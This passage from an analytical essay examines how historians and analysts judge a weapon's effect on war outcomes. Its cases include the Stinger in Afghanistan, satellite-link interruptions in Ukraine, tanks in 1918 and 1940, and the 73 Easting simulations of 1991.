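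For the timing test, the trend matters more than the total. Leshuk had two useful data series. One is Western intelligence agencies' estimates of Soviet and Afghan government aircraft losses. The other comes from a 1987 nationwide survey of farming by the Swedish Committee for Afghanistan, an aid organization. Its teams asked people whether aircraft had bombed or rocketed their villages and farms in each year of the war.

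| Year | Stingers in Afghanistan | Aircraft lost, all causes | People reporting air attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | None | 150–200 | 53% |
| 1986 | A few, from late September | 150–200 | 38% |
| 1987 | Many more, across the country | 150–200 | 22% |
| 1988 | Still arriving | Under 50 | No figure |

Losses did not rise in the missile's first full year, and air attacks were already falling in the year before it. The yearly figures cannot show that the fall began before September 1986, but Leshuk ran an American-funded medical project with 30 clinics in different parts of the country, and his staff reported a sharp drop in air attacks early that year. The timing also fits a change in Soviet strategy, as the Soviet army became more defensive from early 1986 and left more of the ground fighting to its Afghan allies. Westermann cites a count of six offensives with more than 5,000 Soviet troops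 in 1984 and 1985, and one in the last three years of the war.

So the Stinger did not start the decline. Leshuk also argues that it didn't noticeably speed the decline, because the share of people reporting attacks fell by 15 points in 1986 and 16 points in 1987. This argument is weaker, because the share fell by 28 per cent in 1986 and 42 per cent in 1987 relative to the year before, which looks like an acceleration. The 1987 fall is partly exaggerated because the teams finished their work before the end of the year and missed the last attacks, and the data are too rough to show whether the decline sped up.

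The flat losses are ambiguous too, because losses can stay flat even when a weapon is having an effect. If the Soviets were bombing much less and losing just as many aircraft, each attack had become more dangerous for them. Dividing the losses by the share of people reporting attacks gives a crude index of that danger. It rises by about 40 per cent in 1986 and by about 70 per cent in 1987, as one would expect if the Stinger had added to a threat that was already growing. The index is weak evidence, since it counts people who saw attacks and not flights, and the mujahideen were also getting more heavy machine guns and better Soviet-designed missiles.

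### Changes in flying

The evidence that the missile changed how pilots flew is much better. Daoud Rams, who had flown fighters for the Afghan government, said that after the Stinger arrived "we changed all our tactics, altitudes and speed". A Soviet doctor recalled that helicopters had evacuated all the wounded until 1987, when the missile ended most such flights. Helicopters flew lower. Bombers flew higher, where they were safe but less accurate, and Kunkle reports that Soviet soldiers began calling their pilots cosmonauts.

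Supply caravans also changed their habits. Between November 1983 and March 1984, Soviet scouts watched 13 points on the routes from Pakistan and detected 579 movements, 80 per cent of them at night. By early 1988, a journalist who travelled with the mujahideen found the caravans moving easily by day. This change came after the Stinger arrived, as the claim requires, but also when the Soviets were about to leave and had fewer helicopters to send. Westermann gives about 600 Soviet helicopters in 1982, 350 in 1985 and 275 in early 1988, so most of the reduction came before the first Stinger.

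Bombers had already begun to fly higher by the start of 1986 because of machine guns and older missiles. Soviet aircraft also never stopped flying, and Leshuk had photographs from 1987 and 1988 of helicopters searching for fighters at treetop height. The Stinger probably changed Soviet flying a good deal, but it strengthened a trend that had already begun.

The other half of the timing test is to check what happened when the supposed cause weakened. Soviet crews fitted better flares, infrared beacons and devices that spread the exhaust heat. By 1989, on Kunkle's account, these had returned the danger to helicopters to roughly its pre-Stinger level. If the missile had been the main reason for leaving, Soviet leaders now had a reason to reconsider. Some of them did want to slow the withdrawal in January 1989, but out of concern for the Afghan government, and the military argued for completing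 it. This agrees with the dates in suggesting that the Stinger was not the main reason, but it is only modest evidence because governments rarely reverse a withdrawal they have announced to the world.

### Natural experiments

The war in Afghanistan was a single sequence of events in which many things changed. Analysts can attribute outcomes more reliably when there is a natural experiment, an event outside their control that introduces or removes a technology while little else changes. Such events are most useful when they affect only one part of a war, because the unaffected part shows roughly what would have happened otherwise.

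The standard calculation is called difference-in-differences. Suppose an army uses drones with satellite links in two sectors of a front. In May its drones hit 100 enemy vehicles in the north and 80 in the south. On 1 June the links fail in the north but not in the south. In June the drones hit 60 vehicles in the north and 70 in the south.

Comparing before and after in the north gives a fall of 40. But hits in the south also fell, by 10, although nothing happened to the links there. Perhaps it rained more. If the north would have had the same fall of 10, its drones would have hit 90 vehicles with working links. They hit 60, so the failure cost 30:

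(60 − 100) − (70 − 80) = −30

The estimate of 30 lost hits assumes that hits in the two sectors would have changed alike if the links had not failed. If the enemy also brought new jammers to the north in June, and these alone prevented 20 hits, the link failure prevented only 10, but the calculation still gives 30. Analysts cannot test the assumption directly, because they cannot observe what would have happened in June if the links had kept working. It is more believable if hits in the two sectors had risen and fallen together for a year beforehand. Analysts also have to choose whether to assume an equal change in the number of hits or an equal percentage change. Hits in the south fell by 12.5 per cent, and the same percentage fall in the north would have left 87.5, which makes the estimated loss 27.5 instead of 30. The dispute over whether Afghan air attacks fell faster in 1987 depends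 on the same choice.

Spillovers between the sectors are another problem. If the commander sends the idle northern drones south, hits there go up, and the failure looks worse than it was.

In principle, someone could have studied the Stinger this way, because the missiles reached some areas long before others. The early ones went mainly to the border provinces, and the Swedish survey covered the whole country. But the border was also where the Soviets were trying hardest to stop supplies, so there is little reason to think trends there would have matched those in the interior without the missiles. The spillover would also have been severe. Westermann writes that by the end of 1986 pilots had to assume they might meet a Stinger anywhere. If they flew more cautiously over provinces that had none, a comparison between provinces would miss that part of the effect.

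### Intelligence, Starlink and Starshield in Ukraine

The war between Russia and Ukraine has produced several sudden interruptions of this kind, because both armies came to depend on services that outsiders could switch off.

The United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine in early March 2025, after a public quarrel between the two presidents, and resumed about a week later. Ukraine had used this intelligence to find distant targets and get warning of missile attacks. During that week its troops lost most of the territory they still held in Russia's Kursk region, including the town of Sudzha, and some Ukrainian officers blamed the pause.

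The defeat in Kursk came soon after the pause began, but Ukrainian forces there had other problems too. Russian drones had been attacking the main supply road for weeks. On 8 March Russian soldiers came out of a disused gas pipeline behind the Ukrainian lines, an operation that must have taken longer to prepare than the few days since the pause began. Washington had also suspended arms deliveries. Difference-in-differences is of little help because the pause applied to the whole front, leaving no unaffected sector for comparison. But the Ukrainian lines in Donetsk lost the same intelligence and did not collapse, so the pause can hardly have been enough by itself to cause a defeat, though it may have made a bad position in Kursk worse. A week is also a very short time in which to see an effect on ground fighting, because units can go on using what they learned the week before.

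The second interruption hit Russian units that had been using Starlink, a satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX, through terminals bought in third countries. In early February 2026, SpaceX and the Ukrainian government blocked terminals not on an approved list. Russian units lost connections at once, and within about two weeks Ukrainian forces had retaken some ground in the south-east. Press reports compared maps from before and after the cut-off and linked the gains to it. But in the same month, the Russian authorities were also slowing down Telegram, a messaging service that many of their soldiers relied on. The Ukrainians may also have already been planning attacks and timed them to exploit the confusion. In that case, the cut-off affected when they attacked, and perhaps how well the attacks went, but they might have gained some of the ground without it.

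This interruption lasted long enough for analysts to see its later effects. The Royal United Services Institute's *Ukraine Straddles Diverging Fronts* (November 2026) reports that without Starlink, the Russians have struggled to steer drones onto moving targets in the Ukrainian rear. They have begun to get round the problem with mesh networks, in which drones and ground stations relay each other's signals.

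That detail suggests a better comparison than one based on geography. A drone can fly to a bridge or a depot on coordinates set before launch, but to hit a moving lorry its operator usually needs a live link. Hits on fixed targets could therefore serve as the comparison, as the southern sector does in the example. If hits on moving vehicles fell much more than hits on fixed targets after February 2026, the difference would be a fair first estimate of the effect of losing Starlink. The estimate would probably be somewhat too large, because commanders who could no longer hit lorries would have sent more drones against depots.

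The third case is Starshield, SpaceX's service for governments and armed forces. Ukraine uses Starshield terminals to control drones beyond the horizon in what RUSI calls "middle strike", attacks on troops and supplies well behind the Russian front. In autumn 2026 the United States was interfering with the terminals' performance. RUSI expects this to make the attacks less efficient but gives no figure.

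The effect of the interference on Ukraine will be hard to estimate. The Russians are adding air defences, interceptors and specialised jammers in the same area, and late autumn weather makes Ukrainian drones less effective whatever happens to their links. Someone who looked only at the front line could even conclude that the interference did no harm. RUSI judged that Ukraine was gaining the advantage there that November, with more than 35,000 Russian casualties a month and small Ukrainian counterattacks succeeding. Those results have many causes, most of them unrelated to satellite links. A narrower comparison would set Ukrainian strikes beyond the horizon, which need Starshield, against shorter ones that can use ordinary radio. The weather affects both kinds of strike, but Russian jammers and interceptors may not, so an analyst would have to find out where those were before trusting the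 result.

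## Comparing armies that had the same weapon: tanks in 1918 and 1940

Armies usually keep a weapon once they have it, and outsiders rarely disable it in the middle of a war, so analysts can seldom compare the same troops with and without it. Analysts of older wars compare different battles or armies instead. In a controlled comparison, they look for two cases that differ in only one important factor and see whether the results differ. The philosopher John Stuart Mill set out this logic in *A System of Logic* (1843), but he doubted that anyone could apply it to nations, because no two nations differ in only one respect.

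Looser matches can still rule some claims out:

- If two armies had the same weapon and only one of them won, the weapon was not enough to bring victory by itself.
- If an army without the weapon achieved the same result as an army that had it, the weapon was not necessary for that kind of result.
- If two armies differed only in the weapon, and only the army that had it won, the weapon probably made the difference.

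Historians almost never find two armies that differ only in their weapons, so most comparisons can refute a claim but not confirm one. A weapon can also be useful without being necessary or sufficient for victory, just as seat belts save many lives even though some people survive crashes without them and others die wearing them.

### The claim that tanks broke the German army

On 8 August 1918, Allied troops attacked east of Amiens with about 430 British tanks. The Tank Museum's *The Battle of Amiens* says they advanced 11 to 13 kilometres that day, and puts casualties at 12,000 Allied and 27,000 German. Erich Ludendorff, who in practice directed the German army, called 8 August its "black day". The Allies kept attacking until the armistice of 11 November, a period known as the Hundred Days.

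J. F. C. Fuller, chief staff officer of the British Tank Corps until August 1918, wrote in *Tanks in the Great War, 1914-1918* (1920) that after Hamel, a small Australian attack with 60 tanks in July, "the war became a tank war". He conceded that the Allies might have won without tanks, but thought it extremely unlikely that 59 British divisions could have beaten 99 German ones in three months without them. That is mainly a claim about how quickly the Allies won, and it is much more careful than his statement in the same book that weapons make up 99 per cent of victory.

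Fuller supported his case by comparing two British battles of 1917. At Cambrai in November, the British advanced as far in twelve hours as they had in ninety days at the Third Battle of Ypres earlier that year. They suffered about 5,000 infantry casualties at Cambrai and about a quarter of a million at Ypres. But Fuller also says that the army already had the same model of tank in July, and that the Tank Corps had hardly grown since then. The British had used these tanks at Ypres too, where many sank in the mud. The tanks alone therefore cannot explain the difference in results.

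Several other things had changed. The ground at Cambrai was firm. The British gunners aimed by map and calculation, without the ranging shots that usually warned defenders of an attack. *Im Zeichen des „Tankdrachen“* (Fasse, 2007), a German doctoral thesis on tanks and the defence against them, describes the defenders as few and tired, in a sector nicknamed the "sanatorium".

German commanders also blamed tanks. On 2 October 1918 Major von dem Bussche, speaking for the high command, told party leaders in the Reichstag that tanks and a shortage of replacements had made victory impossible. After the war this claim grew into the legend of "General Tank", which Fasse thinks officers used to hide their own mistakes. He points out that Field Marshal Hindenburg, explaining the defeat in December 1918, blamed the growing number of enemies, the collapse of Germany's allies, and shortages at home,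 and did not mention tanks. A German chief of staff noted on 3 October that Ludendorff considered the campaign lost because of events in the Balkans, where Bulgaria had just surrendered.

Bussche's speech shows that the tank explanation dates from before the war ended. But the high command badly wanted an armistice by then, and blaming enemy tanks was more comfortable than blaming its own failed offensives.

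### Tanks in action after Amiens

The number of tanks fighting at Amiens fell from 430 on 8 August to 38 on 11 August (Blaber 2015, *Tanks in the 'Hundred Days' 1918*). The usual figures for 9 and 10 August are about 145 and fewer than 90, and six tanks fought on 12 August. The advance slowed over the same days, as one would expect if it had depended on tanks. But it would probably have slowed anyway, because German reserves were arriving and the Allied infantry had moved beyond the range of many of their own guns.

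Many of the missing tanks had broken down or got stuck, and heat and exhaust fumes had made crews ill. A crew could generally fight for about eight hours and then needed two days' rest. By 27 September the army had handed over 582 tanks for salvage, and its official history counted only 14 of them as beyond repair.

The rest of the campaign is a better test. Blaber reports figures from the Tank Corps commander, who counted an action each time a tank went into battle. The last column shows the number of actions per day of fighting.

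| Period in 1918 | Days on which tanks fought | Tank actions | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–31 August | 14 | 1,184 | 85 |
| September | 9 | 397 | 44 |
| 1–20 October | 9 | 309 | 34 |

The British Fourth Army, which had attacked at Amiens, covered more ground in the last six weeks of the war than in August, even though it had fewer tanks. The historian J. P. Harris, whose work Blaber draws on, argues that waiting for tanks would only have delayed the attacks. So the army did not need large numbers of tanks to keep advancing. But the damage tanks did in August may have made the later advances easier, because an army that has lost so many men and guns is easier to push back, whatever weapons the attacker uses.

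The battle of 29 September 1918 shows how misleading it can be to compare just two attacks. The British 46th Division crossed the steep-sided St Quentin Canal with lifebelts, boats and a captured bridge, before tanks could get across to help, and took about 4,000 prisoners. A few kilometres to the north, the canal ran through a tunnel, so tanks could drive over it. American and Australian divisions attacked there with more than 100 tanks and struggled much more. Two of the tank battalions sent in 68 tanks, of which 14 reached their objectives.

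The divisions also differed in how well artillery protected them, so their results don't show that tanks did harm. One of the American divisions had to start about a kilometre behind its planned line, so the artillery barrage fell too far ahead to protect it. The 46th Division advanced close behind an exceptionally heavy barrage.

### A breakthrough with nine tanks

On 21 March 1918 the Germans broke through the British front near St Quentin and advanced up to 60 kilometres over the next two weeks. They had nine tanks in action that morning, five of them captured from the British. About 6,600 guns fired a short, very heavy bombardment. Small groups of infantry then slipped past the strongest positions and left them for the troops behind. The Western Front Association's *Tanks and Storm Troopers* presents these tactics and the tank as answers to the same deadlock, and describes the tactics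 as cheaper and more immediately available.

An army could break a trench line without tanks. Fasse quotes the historian Corelli Barnett, who judged that the British tanks in August 1918 achieved no greater breakthrough or demoralization than the German attack in March.

Tanks may have affected casualties more than the amount of ground taken. On 21 March the Germans lost about 40,000 men and inflicted about as many casualties. At Amiens the Allies inflicted more than twice as many casualties as they suffered. The defenders' condition may explain part of this difference, since the British in March were in better condition than the Germans in August. The German attack also covered a front roughly four times as long, so the attackers' losses per kilometre were about the same in both battles.

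Tim Travers, a historian of the British army, compares two battles that were more alike. In July 1918 the British took the village of Météren with infantry and artillery, and took Hamel with infantry, artillery and tanks. Travers thinks the army lost confidence in tanks at the end of August and went back to relying on infantry and artillery. It kept winning, but with heavy casualties that more attacks like the one at Hamel might have reduced.

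Hyatt (1993), in *Technology and the Great War*, replies that so many tanks were lost, and commanders turned to other methods, because the tanks were slow and fragile. Blaber also finds no sign that headquarters had turned against tanks, but he shows that the Tank Corps was keeping some back for 1919. On 9 November, its training schools had 205 tanks and its fighting brigades had 240. More tanks could have fought in the autumn, though the army would also have had to find crews, spare parts and space on the railways for them. Travers's counterfactual is therefore realistic only if it assumes a moderate increase in the number of tanks.

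### Why the Germans could not recover

At Cambrai the Germans gathered reserves and counterattacked after ten days, recovering much of the lost ground, but after Amiens they could only slow the Allies. Both battles had begun with massed tanks, surprise and morning mist against weak defenders. Fasse concludes that the main difference was the German shortage of men at Amiens. The comparison is good but imperfect, because the tanks at Amiens were more reliable and the Allies had learned to stop an attack when resistance stiffened and begin another elsewhere.

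Germany had lost somewhere between 800,000 and a million men in its offensives from March to July and could not replace them. On 17 July each company in one Bavarian division had 20 to 25 riflemen and about 15 machine-gunners. More than a million American soldiers were in France by August.

Influenza put hundreds of thousands of German soldiers out of action in June and July. It also struck the Allies and slowed British tank production, so it helps explain the outcome only if it hurt the Germans more. It probably did, since they had worse food and fewer replacements.

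The Allied naval blockade had been cutting off food and raw materials for years, which helps to explain why the German army was so worn out by 1918. But such gradual pressure cannot by itself explain why the front gave way that August and not a year earlier. The blockade also helps to explain why Germany had so few tanks. Late in the war, German officials found that they lacked the fuel for the 670 light tanks planned for the following spring. The tank shortage was partly a result of the wider shortages that were also wearing down the army.

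Boff (2012) compared the British Third Army with the Germans facing it. Historians had attributed the German defeat to numbers, failing morale, British tactics or British generalship. According to the summary in Roads to the Great War (2024), he found that none of these was sufficient alone, and that victory required serious German failures as well as British success.

### The tanks of 1940

In May 1940 Germany attacked France, Belgium and the Netherlands, and France asked for an armistice within six weeks. This time both sides had thousands of tanks. Karl-Heinz Frieser, a German officer and historian, compares them in *The Blitzkrieg Legend* (1995; English translation 2005), the standard revisionist history of the campaign.

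| | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | About 3,250 | About 2,440 |
| Thickest armour on the better types | 40–60 mm | 30 mm |
| Main guns on the better types | 47 mm, and 75 mm in the heavy Char B | 37 mm, and short 75 mm |
| Radios | None in most tanks | In nearly all, though many could only receive |
| Organization | About half spread among the infantry, most of the rest in armoured and mechanized divisions | All in ten armoured divisions |

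British and Belgian tanks added to the Allied total. About 60 per cent of the German tanks were light models armed with machine guns or a 20 mm gun. In the village of Stonne, one Char B destroyed 13 German tanks and drove away after about 140 hits, none of which penetrated its armour.

The side with more tanks, thicker armour and bigger guns lost. Some other differences in the table may help explain why. German commanders could direct moving tanks by radio and concentrate them in one place. Most French tanks had one-man turrets, so the commander also had to load and aim the gun. But we can't tell from the table alone how much these differences mattered, because the armies also differed in planning, air support and much else.

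### Crossing the Meuse

The Germans sent seven of their ten armoured divisions through the wooded hills of the Ardennes, where the French did not expect a quick attack. The leading troops reached the river Meuse at Sedan on the evening of 12 May and attacked across it the next day. Nearly 1,500 aircraft supported the attack, and dive-bombers struck the defenders for hours. Infantry and engineers then paddled across in rubber boats and took the bunkers one by one. Tanks fired from the German-held bank, but none crossed until engineers finished a bridge that night.

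In the evening, before that bridge was ready, French gunners near the village of Bulson heard a false rumour that German tanks were behind them. They fled, and the panic spread through their division. No German tanks had crossed yet, but the French would hardly have believed the rumour if the German army had had none, so tanks may still have helped to cause the collapse.

The 1940 campaign allows a comparison between two battles, at Gembloux in Belgium and at Sedan in France. On 14 and 15 May, two German armoured divisions attacked French infantry and artillery at Gembloux and failed to break through. The French withdrew soon afterwards, largely because of the defeat at Sedan. German armoured divisions were therefore not enough by themselves to break a prepared defence. The French troops at Gembloux were also better trained than the reservists at Sedan and faced a weaker air attack, so comparing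 the two battles does not show which of these differences mattered most.

Ernest May, an American historian, puts more weight on intelligence and command. In *Strange Victory* (2000), he argues that the Allies were stronger overall and would probably have won if they had foreseen the attack through the Ardennes. German planners had tested their ideas in war games during the winter, and the intelligence officer who played the Allied commanders made them react slowly, as he expected them to in reality. French intelligence had collected many signs of the coming attack, but nobody was responsible for relating them to French plans. The French commander sent his best mobile troops north into Belgium and the Netherlands.

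Frieser gives more credit to officers at the front, especially Heinz Guderian, who commanded the three armoured divisions at Sedan and pressed on when his superiors wanted him to wait. The two accounts are compatible, since May explains why the French were weak at Sedan and Frieser explains why the Germans exploited the gap before the French could close it.

### From the Meuse to the Channel

Tanks were much more important after the crossing at Sedan. They reached the Channel coast, about 250 kilometres away, on 20 May and cut off the Allied armies in Belgium. In March 1918 the Germans had also broken the front, but they advanced on foot, and Allied reserves arrived by train and lorry in time to stop them. Most of the German army of 1940 still relied on marching and horses, and would have advanced little faster than in 1918. Soldiers in lorries could have matched the tanks' pace on open roads,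 but a few machine guns in a village would have stopped them.

The comparison with 1918 does not isolate the effect of tanks, because the Germans of 1940 also had radios and strong air support, and the French had sent their main mobile reserve to the Netherlands. Tanks were secondary in the battle for the river crossing. They were probably necessary for the encirclement that decided the campaign, since it is hard to see how the Germans could have reached the sea so quickly without them.

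### The "Blitzkrieg" explanation

The usual explanation of this victory is that Germany had invented *Blitzkrieg*, or lightning war, a doctrine of quick victory through tanks and aircraft. A few German military writers had used the word in the 1930s, but Western journalists popularized it after the invasion of Poland in 1939, and German propagandists adopted it after the fall of France. Defeated French commanders also had reason to blame their loss on irresistible machines, and some estimates of the number of German tanks were far too high.

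Frieser found no such plan for winning wars. German industry was preparing for a long war, and only 16 of about 157 divisions were armoured or motorized. Many generals thought the Ardennes plan reckless, and senior commanders repeatedly ordered the tanks to halt. On his account, the Germans combined older ideas about manoeuvre with new equipment, took great risks and were lucky, and people then mistook the result for a deliberate plan.

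The German leadership came to believe in it too, and expected to defeat the Soviet Union in a few months in 1941. Germany attacked with more tanks than it had used in France and encircled huge numbers of Soviet troops, but it failed to take Moscow and the war went on. The Soviet Union had far more space and far larger reserves than France, so the tactics that had won in France could not decide this campaign.

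### Why pairs of cases mislead

Chance alone can make a comparison of two battles misleading. Suppose that tanks raise an army's chance of winning a battle from 40 to 70 per cent, and an analyst compares one battle fought with tanks to one fought without them. Even if the armies are otherwise identical, there is a 42 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6) that only the army with tanks won, and a 12 per cent chance (0.3 × 0.4) that only the army without them won. In the remaining 46 per cent of cases, both armies won or both lost, so tanks seem to have made no difference. More than half of such comparisons would therefore hide or reverse a very large effect.

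Choosing pairs after seeing the results makes this worse. An analyst who looks through ten pairs has a 72 per cent chance of finding at least one in which tanks seem to do harm, and can then write about that one. An enthusiast for tanks can cite Cambrai and Ypres, and a sceptic can cite March 1918. One remedy is to set a rule for choosing pairs before looking at the results, but historians seldom do this, partly because there are few suitable battles.

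The records omit some important differences. One British tank battalion credited much of its success with the Australians to having trained with them earlier, but a list of tanks and divisions does not show which units had trained together. Reports can also be wrong. Fasse cites a German army group's warning of 27 August 1918 that conditions at the front were very different from what the higher command believed. A historian who matches two German divisions by their reported strength may be comparing a fairly fresh division with an exhausted one. Such errors matter less when differently equipped units of one army fight the same enemy within a few days, as some American units did in 1991.

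## Re-fighting a tank battle by computer: 73 Easting, 1991

In the last week of February 1991, American units with very different tanks attacked Iraqi forces in and around Kuwait, and nearly all of them won with hardly any losses. Biddle, then an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research centre that works for the US Defense Department, tried to explain why the losses were so low. The coalition had 795,000 troops in the war and lost about 240, fewer than one in 3,000. Israel's loss rate in its quick victory of 1967 was more than ten times as high, and Germany's in Poland and France in 1939 and 1940 was more than twenty times as high.

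Most people had expected the coalition to win, but not with so few losses. Afterwards, according to The Dupuy Institute, both those who credit victories to technology and those who credit them to better soldiers thought the result favoured their view. Biddle argued that losses were so low because technology and skill had strengthened each other's effects, and that neither was a sufficient explanation alone. He supported this with the history of the ground war and a computer simulation of one battle.

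### The ground war

Iraq had placed 26 divisions of conscript infantry along the border, nine better army divisions behind them, and eight Republican Guard divisions further back. On 24 February two US Marine divisions attacked near the coast. Two army corps went round the western end of the Iraqi line, and most of the conscripts they met surrendered.

Two days later one of these corps, VII Corps, reached the Guard. Iraq's remaining troops were trying to escape through Basra, and perhaps six Guard and army divisions had moved into VII Corps's path to keep the road open. Those divisions fought, and VII Corps destroyed them in about 41 hours. It put as many as 1,350 tanks out of action and lost 47 dead and at most 36 armoured vehicles to enemy fire.

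### Why one cause was not enough

Bombing alone probably did not keep the attackers' losses low, because many Iraqis were still able and willing to fight on 24 February. Biddle estimates that the crews of at least 600 of the surviving tanks resisted, along with those of 600 other armoured vehicles. For comparison, the whole German army in Normandy had fewer than 500 tanks in July 1944. Some Guard infantrymen hid until American vehicles had driven past, then fired rockets at them from behind.

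These troops did about four times worse than the Arab armies of 1967, even without counting anything the bombing destroyed. Those armies had 2,250 tanks and destroyed about 300 Israeli ones, or one for every seven or eight of their own. In 1991 the 1,200 Iraqi vehicles in Biddle's low estimate destroyed about 40 coalition vehicles, or one for every 30. Biddle admits that this comparison is crude, since weapons other than tanks also destroy tanks.

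The next candidate is the American M1A1 tank, which had a powerful 120 mm gun, advanced armour and thermal sights that form an image from heat and so work in darkness and dust. Most of the Marines' tanks were M60A1s, a 1960s model with none of these, yet the Marines lost fewer tanks than the Army, both in number and as a share of their force. So the M1A1 was not necessary for a victory with few losses over the troops the Marines met. The comparison is weaker evidence about fighting the Republican Guard, because Marine crews may have had an easier task. The Marine Corps estimated that most of the Iraqi armoured vehicles destroyed on its front were empty at the time.

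Good tanks were not enough either. At the Army's National Training Center in the Mojave Desert, American units with M1A1s have fought hundreds of mock battles against a resident force that simulates Soviet-designed T-72s, the Guard's best tanks. The resident force almost always wins. It is very skilled, but it also fights on the same ground all year, so skill may not fully explain its wins.

Strategy and numbers are not much better as explanations. The western sweep avoided most of the border defences, but the main battles with the Guard were frontal attacks on its positions. At Medina Ridge, an American brigade destroyed a Guard brigade of about its own size with no American deaths.

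Biddle infers that the remaining explanation, the difference in skill, cannot account for 1991 alone, though the difference was certainly large. The Israelis in 1967, the British against the Italians in North Africa in 1941 and the Royal Marines against Argentine conscripts in 1982 also had much better troops than their enemies, and all had loss rates at least ten times higher than the coalition's. This is the weakest of his comparisons because nobody has a scale for measuring skill, and the gap in 1991 might have been wider than in the earlier wars.

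### Rebuilding a battle vehicle by vehicle

The battle Biddle used is named after 73 Easting, a north–south line on the Army's maps. On the afternoon of 26 February, three troops (companies) of the US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment were scouting ahead of VII Corps in a sandstorm when they ran into a brigade of the Guard's Tawakalna division. Captain H. R. McMaster's troop had nine M1A1s and 12 Bradleys, lightly armoured vehicles with a cannon and anti-tank missiles. It hit 69 Iraqi armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. By the end of the fighting, the three troops had destroyed 113 and lost two Bradleys, one to Iraqi fire and one to friendly fire.

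The Army, IDA and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA decided to record the battle in more detail than any earlier battle. *73 Easting* (Orlansky and Thorpe, 1992) describes how the team walked the battlefield, interviewed the participants and went through the records, including radio traffic. According to Defense Media Network, the team mapped every Iraqi wreck and retraced the movement of each American vehicle. It then built a moving three-dimensional picture of the battle on SIMNET, a network of vehicle simulators. Participants watched it and pointed out mistakes, and the team corrected the data.

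Analysts moved the data to Janus, an Army combat simulation, so they could rerun the battle with changes. Each vehicle in Janus has a position, a route, sensors and weapons. The program calculates which vehicles can see which others and uses chance to determine whether each shot hits and what it destroys. Runs with the same settings can therefore end differently, so analysts average the results of several.

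Christenson and Zirkle (1992), in *73 Easting Battle Replication*, built the first Janus version at IDA. They entered the printed data by hand, placing each vehicle within about five metres of its recorded position. On the American side they had 28 tanks and 37 Bradleys, and on the Iraqi side 58 tanks and 33 armoured troop carriers. They also had to improvise:

- The Army's sandstorm settings would not run in their copy of Janus, so they chose clear weather and limited ordinary sights to 400 metres.
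- They lacked data on the depleted uranium shells that the American tanks had fired, and used older types.
- Nobody knew how many Iraqi vehicles had been empty, so they assumed that all had crews.
- They left out the Iraqi counterattacks for lack of reliable information.

Christenson and Zirkle expected to have to adjust the settings until the simulated losses matched the real ones, but they matched closely without any adjustment. This is reassuring, though other results fitted less well. The simulated American tanks fired 477 rounds, while the real ones fired about 125. Christenson and Zirkle attribute the difference mainly to the simulation's weaker shells and to shots at empty sand banks. A simulation can evidently get the losses right even when its shooting is quite unlike the real shooting.

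Checking a model against a battle whose result is already known is called retrodiction. *Recreating the Battle of 73 Easting in a Constructive Combat Model* (Daniels and Petty, 2012) applied the same test to another program, VR-Forces. Retrodiction is useful, but 73 Easting is an easy test to pass because the real battle was so one-sided. Any model in which the Americans see and hit the Iraqis first will produce about the right losses. That model may still be badly wrong about more even fights, which make up most of the interesting counterfactuals.

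### Eight versions of the battle

Biddle picked a set of runs that vary two Iraqi errors, two American technologies and one American strength.

The Iraqis had piled loose sand around their tanks instead of digging the tanks into the ground. The piles stood out on the flat desert, and American shells passed straight through them. The Iraqi outposts also failed to warn the main position of the attack. A one-word radio message would have been enough, and so would an agreement to treat silence from the outposts as an alarm.

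The technologies were thermal sights and the systems for suppressing air defences. The latter gave the coalition control of the air. The storm kept aircraft from supporting the three troops that afternoon, but after weeks of bombing, Iraqi crews had learned to stay out of their tanks, the main targets, and to run for shelter when they heard explosions. Many seem to have mistaken the first American shells for an air raid. In one troop's sector, the Americans noticed no Iraqi fire until 18 minutes after contact with the main Iraqi position.

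The Americans' strength was their tight formation, which the regiment had kept through a long advance in bad weather. The Americans had 68 armoured vehicles, including three for artillery observers.

| Conditions in the simulation | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| As in the actual battle | 2 |
| Both Iraqi errors corrected | Almost 50 |
| Only the positions corrected | 5 |
| Only the warning corrected | About 2 |
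| No thermal sights; Iraqis warned but badly dug in | 39 |
| No thermal sights; both Iraqi errors | 16 |
| No thermal sights or air supremacy; both Iraqi errors | 40 |
| As in the actual battle, but American formation strung out | More than 25 |

The Americans lose most when the Iraqis correct both errors. A good tank position is a ramp, with a deep end where the tank is below ground and only its commander can see out, and a shallow end from which it can fire. The Iraqi tanks stay hidden until their commanders see a target. Thermal sights can't find a buried tank, so the shooting begins at short range, where the Iraqis can see too. Their crews are also ready, because they have been warned. Iraqi losses fall from 86 vehicles to about 30.

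Correcting only one of the Iraqis' errors hardly helps them. If they dig in properly but get no warning, the Americans reach them while many crews are still in their shelters, and destroy the tanks at close range. If they get a warning but stay behind their sand piles, the crews are ready but cannot see any targets. In the storm, thermal sights gave the Americans a range advantage of more than 1,600 metres.

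Without thermal sights, neither side can see far. Iraqi crews who have been warned wait in stationary tanks and destroy 39 American vehicles. Without a warning, many crews are in their shelters for the first few minutes, and American losses fall to 16. If the coalition also lacks control of the air, the crews have no reason to leave their tanks, so the lack of a warning hurts them much less. American losses rise to 40, about the same as with a warning.

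In the last run, the Americans arrive in nine small groups, three kilometres apart. Each group destroys some Iraqi vehicles from a distance, but enough survive to hit the group as it comes closer.

In these runs, the effect of warning the Iraqis depends on both the Americans' thermal sights and how well the Iraqis are dug in. When the Americans have the sights and the Iraqis are badly dug in, a warning adds nothing to American vehicle losses. Without the sights, the same warning adds 23 vehicles to those losses. With the sights but against well-dug positions, it adds about 45.

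### Technology and differences in skill

Biddle concludes that modern weapons make mistakes much more damaging. By "skill" he means both force employment and how well soldiers carry it out. A skilled army with advanced weapons can destroy an unskilled one with almost no losses, as in 1991, but it gains much less from those weapons against an enemy who makes few mistakes. Biddle compares technology to a wedge that drives skilled and unskilled armies further apart. He therefore warned the United States against paying for new weapons by cutting training. He later developed the idea in his book *Military Power*, and the Atlantic Council's *Technology or Skill?* lists it first among three current schools of thought on what makes an army effective.

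The first half of this conclusion has better support than the second. None of the eight runs pits a fully competent Iraqi defence against Americans without thermal sights, so the runs show that the sights did not keep American losses low against a good defence, but not how much they helped.

Christenson and Zirkle had used the same base scenario and emphasized the technology. In one test they gave the Iraqis thermal sights too. With their tanks facing as they had in the real battle, the Iraqis destroyed nearly two vehicles for each one they lost. With the Iraqi tanks also turned to face the attack, the Americans lost about 65 of 67 vehicles. Christenson and Zirkle reasonably called American superiority in sensors a major driver of the outcome. Biddle improved the Iraqis' tactics and found that skill was decisive. Both findings are correct, because the victory depended on both advantages and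 each study removed a different one.

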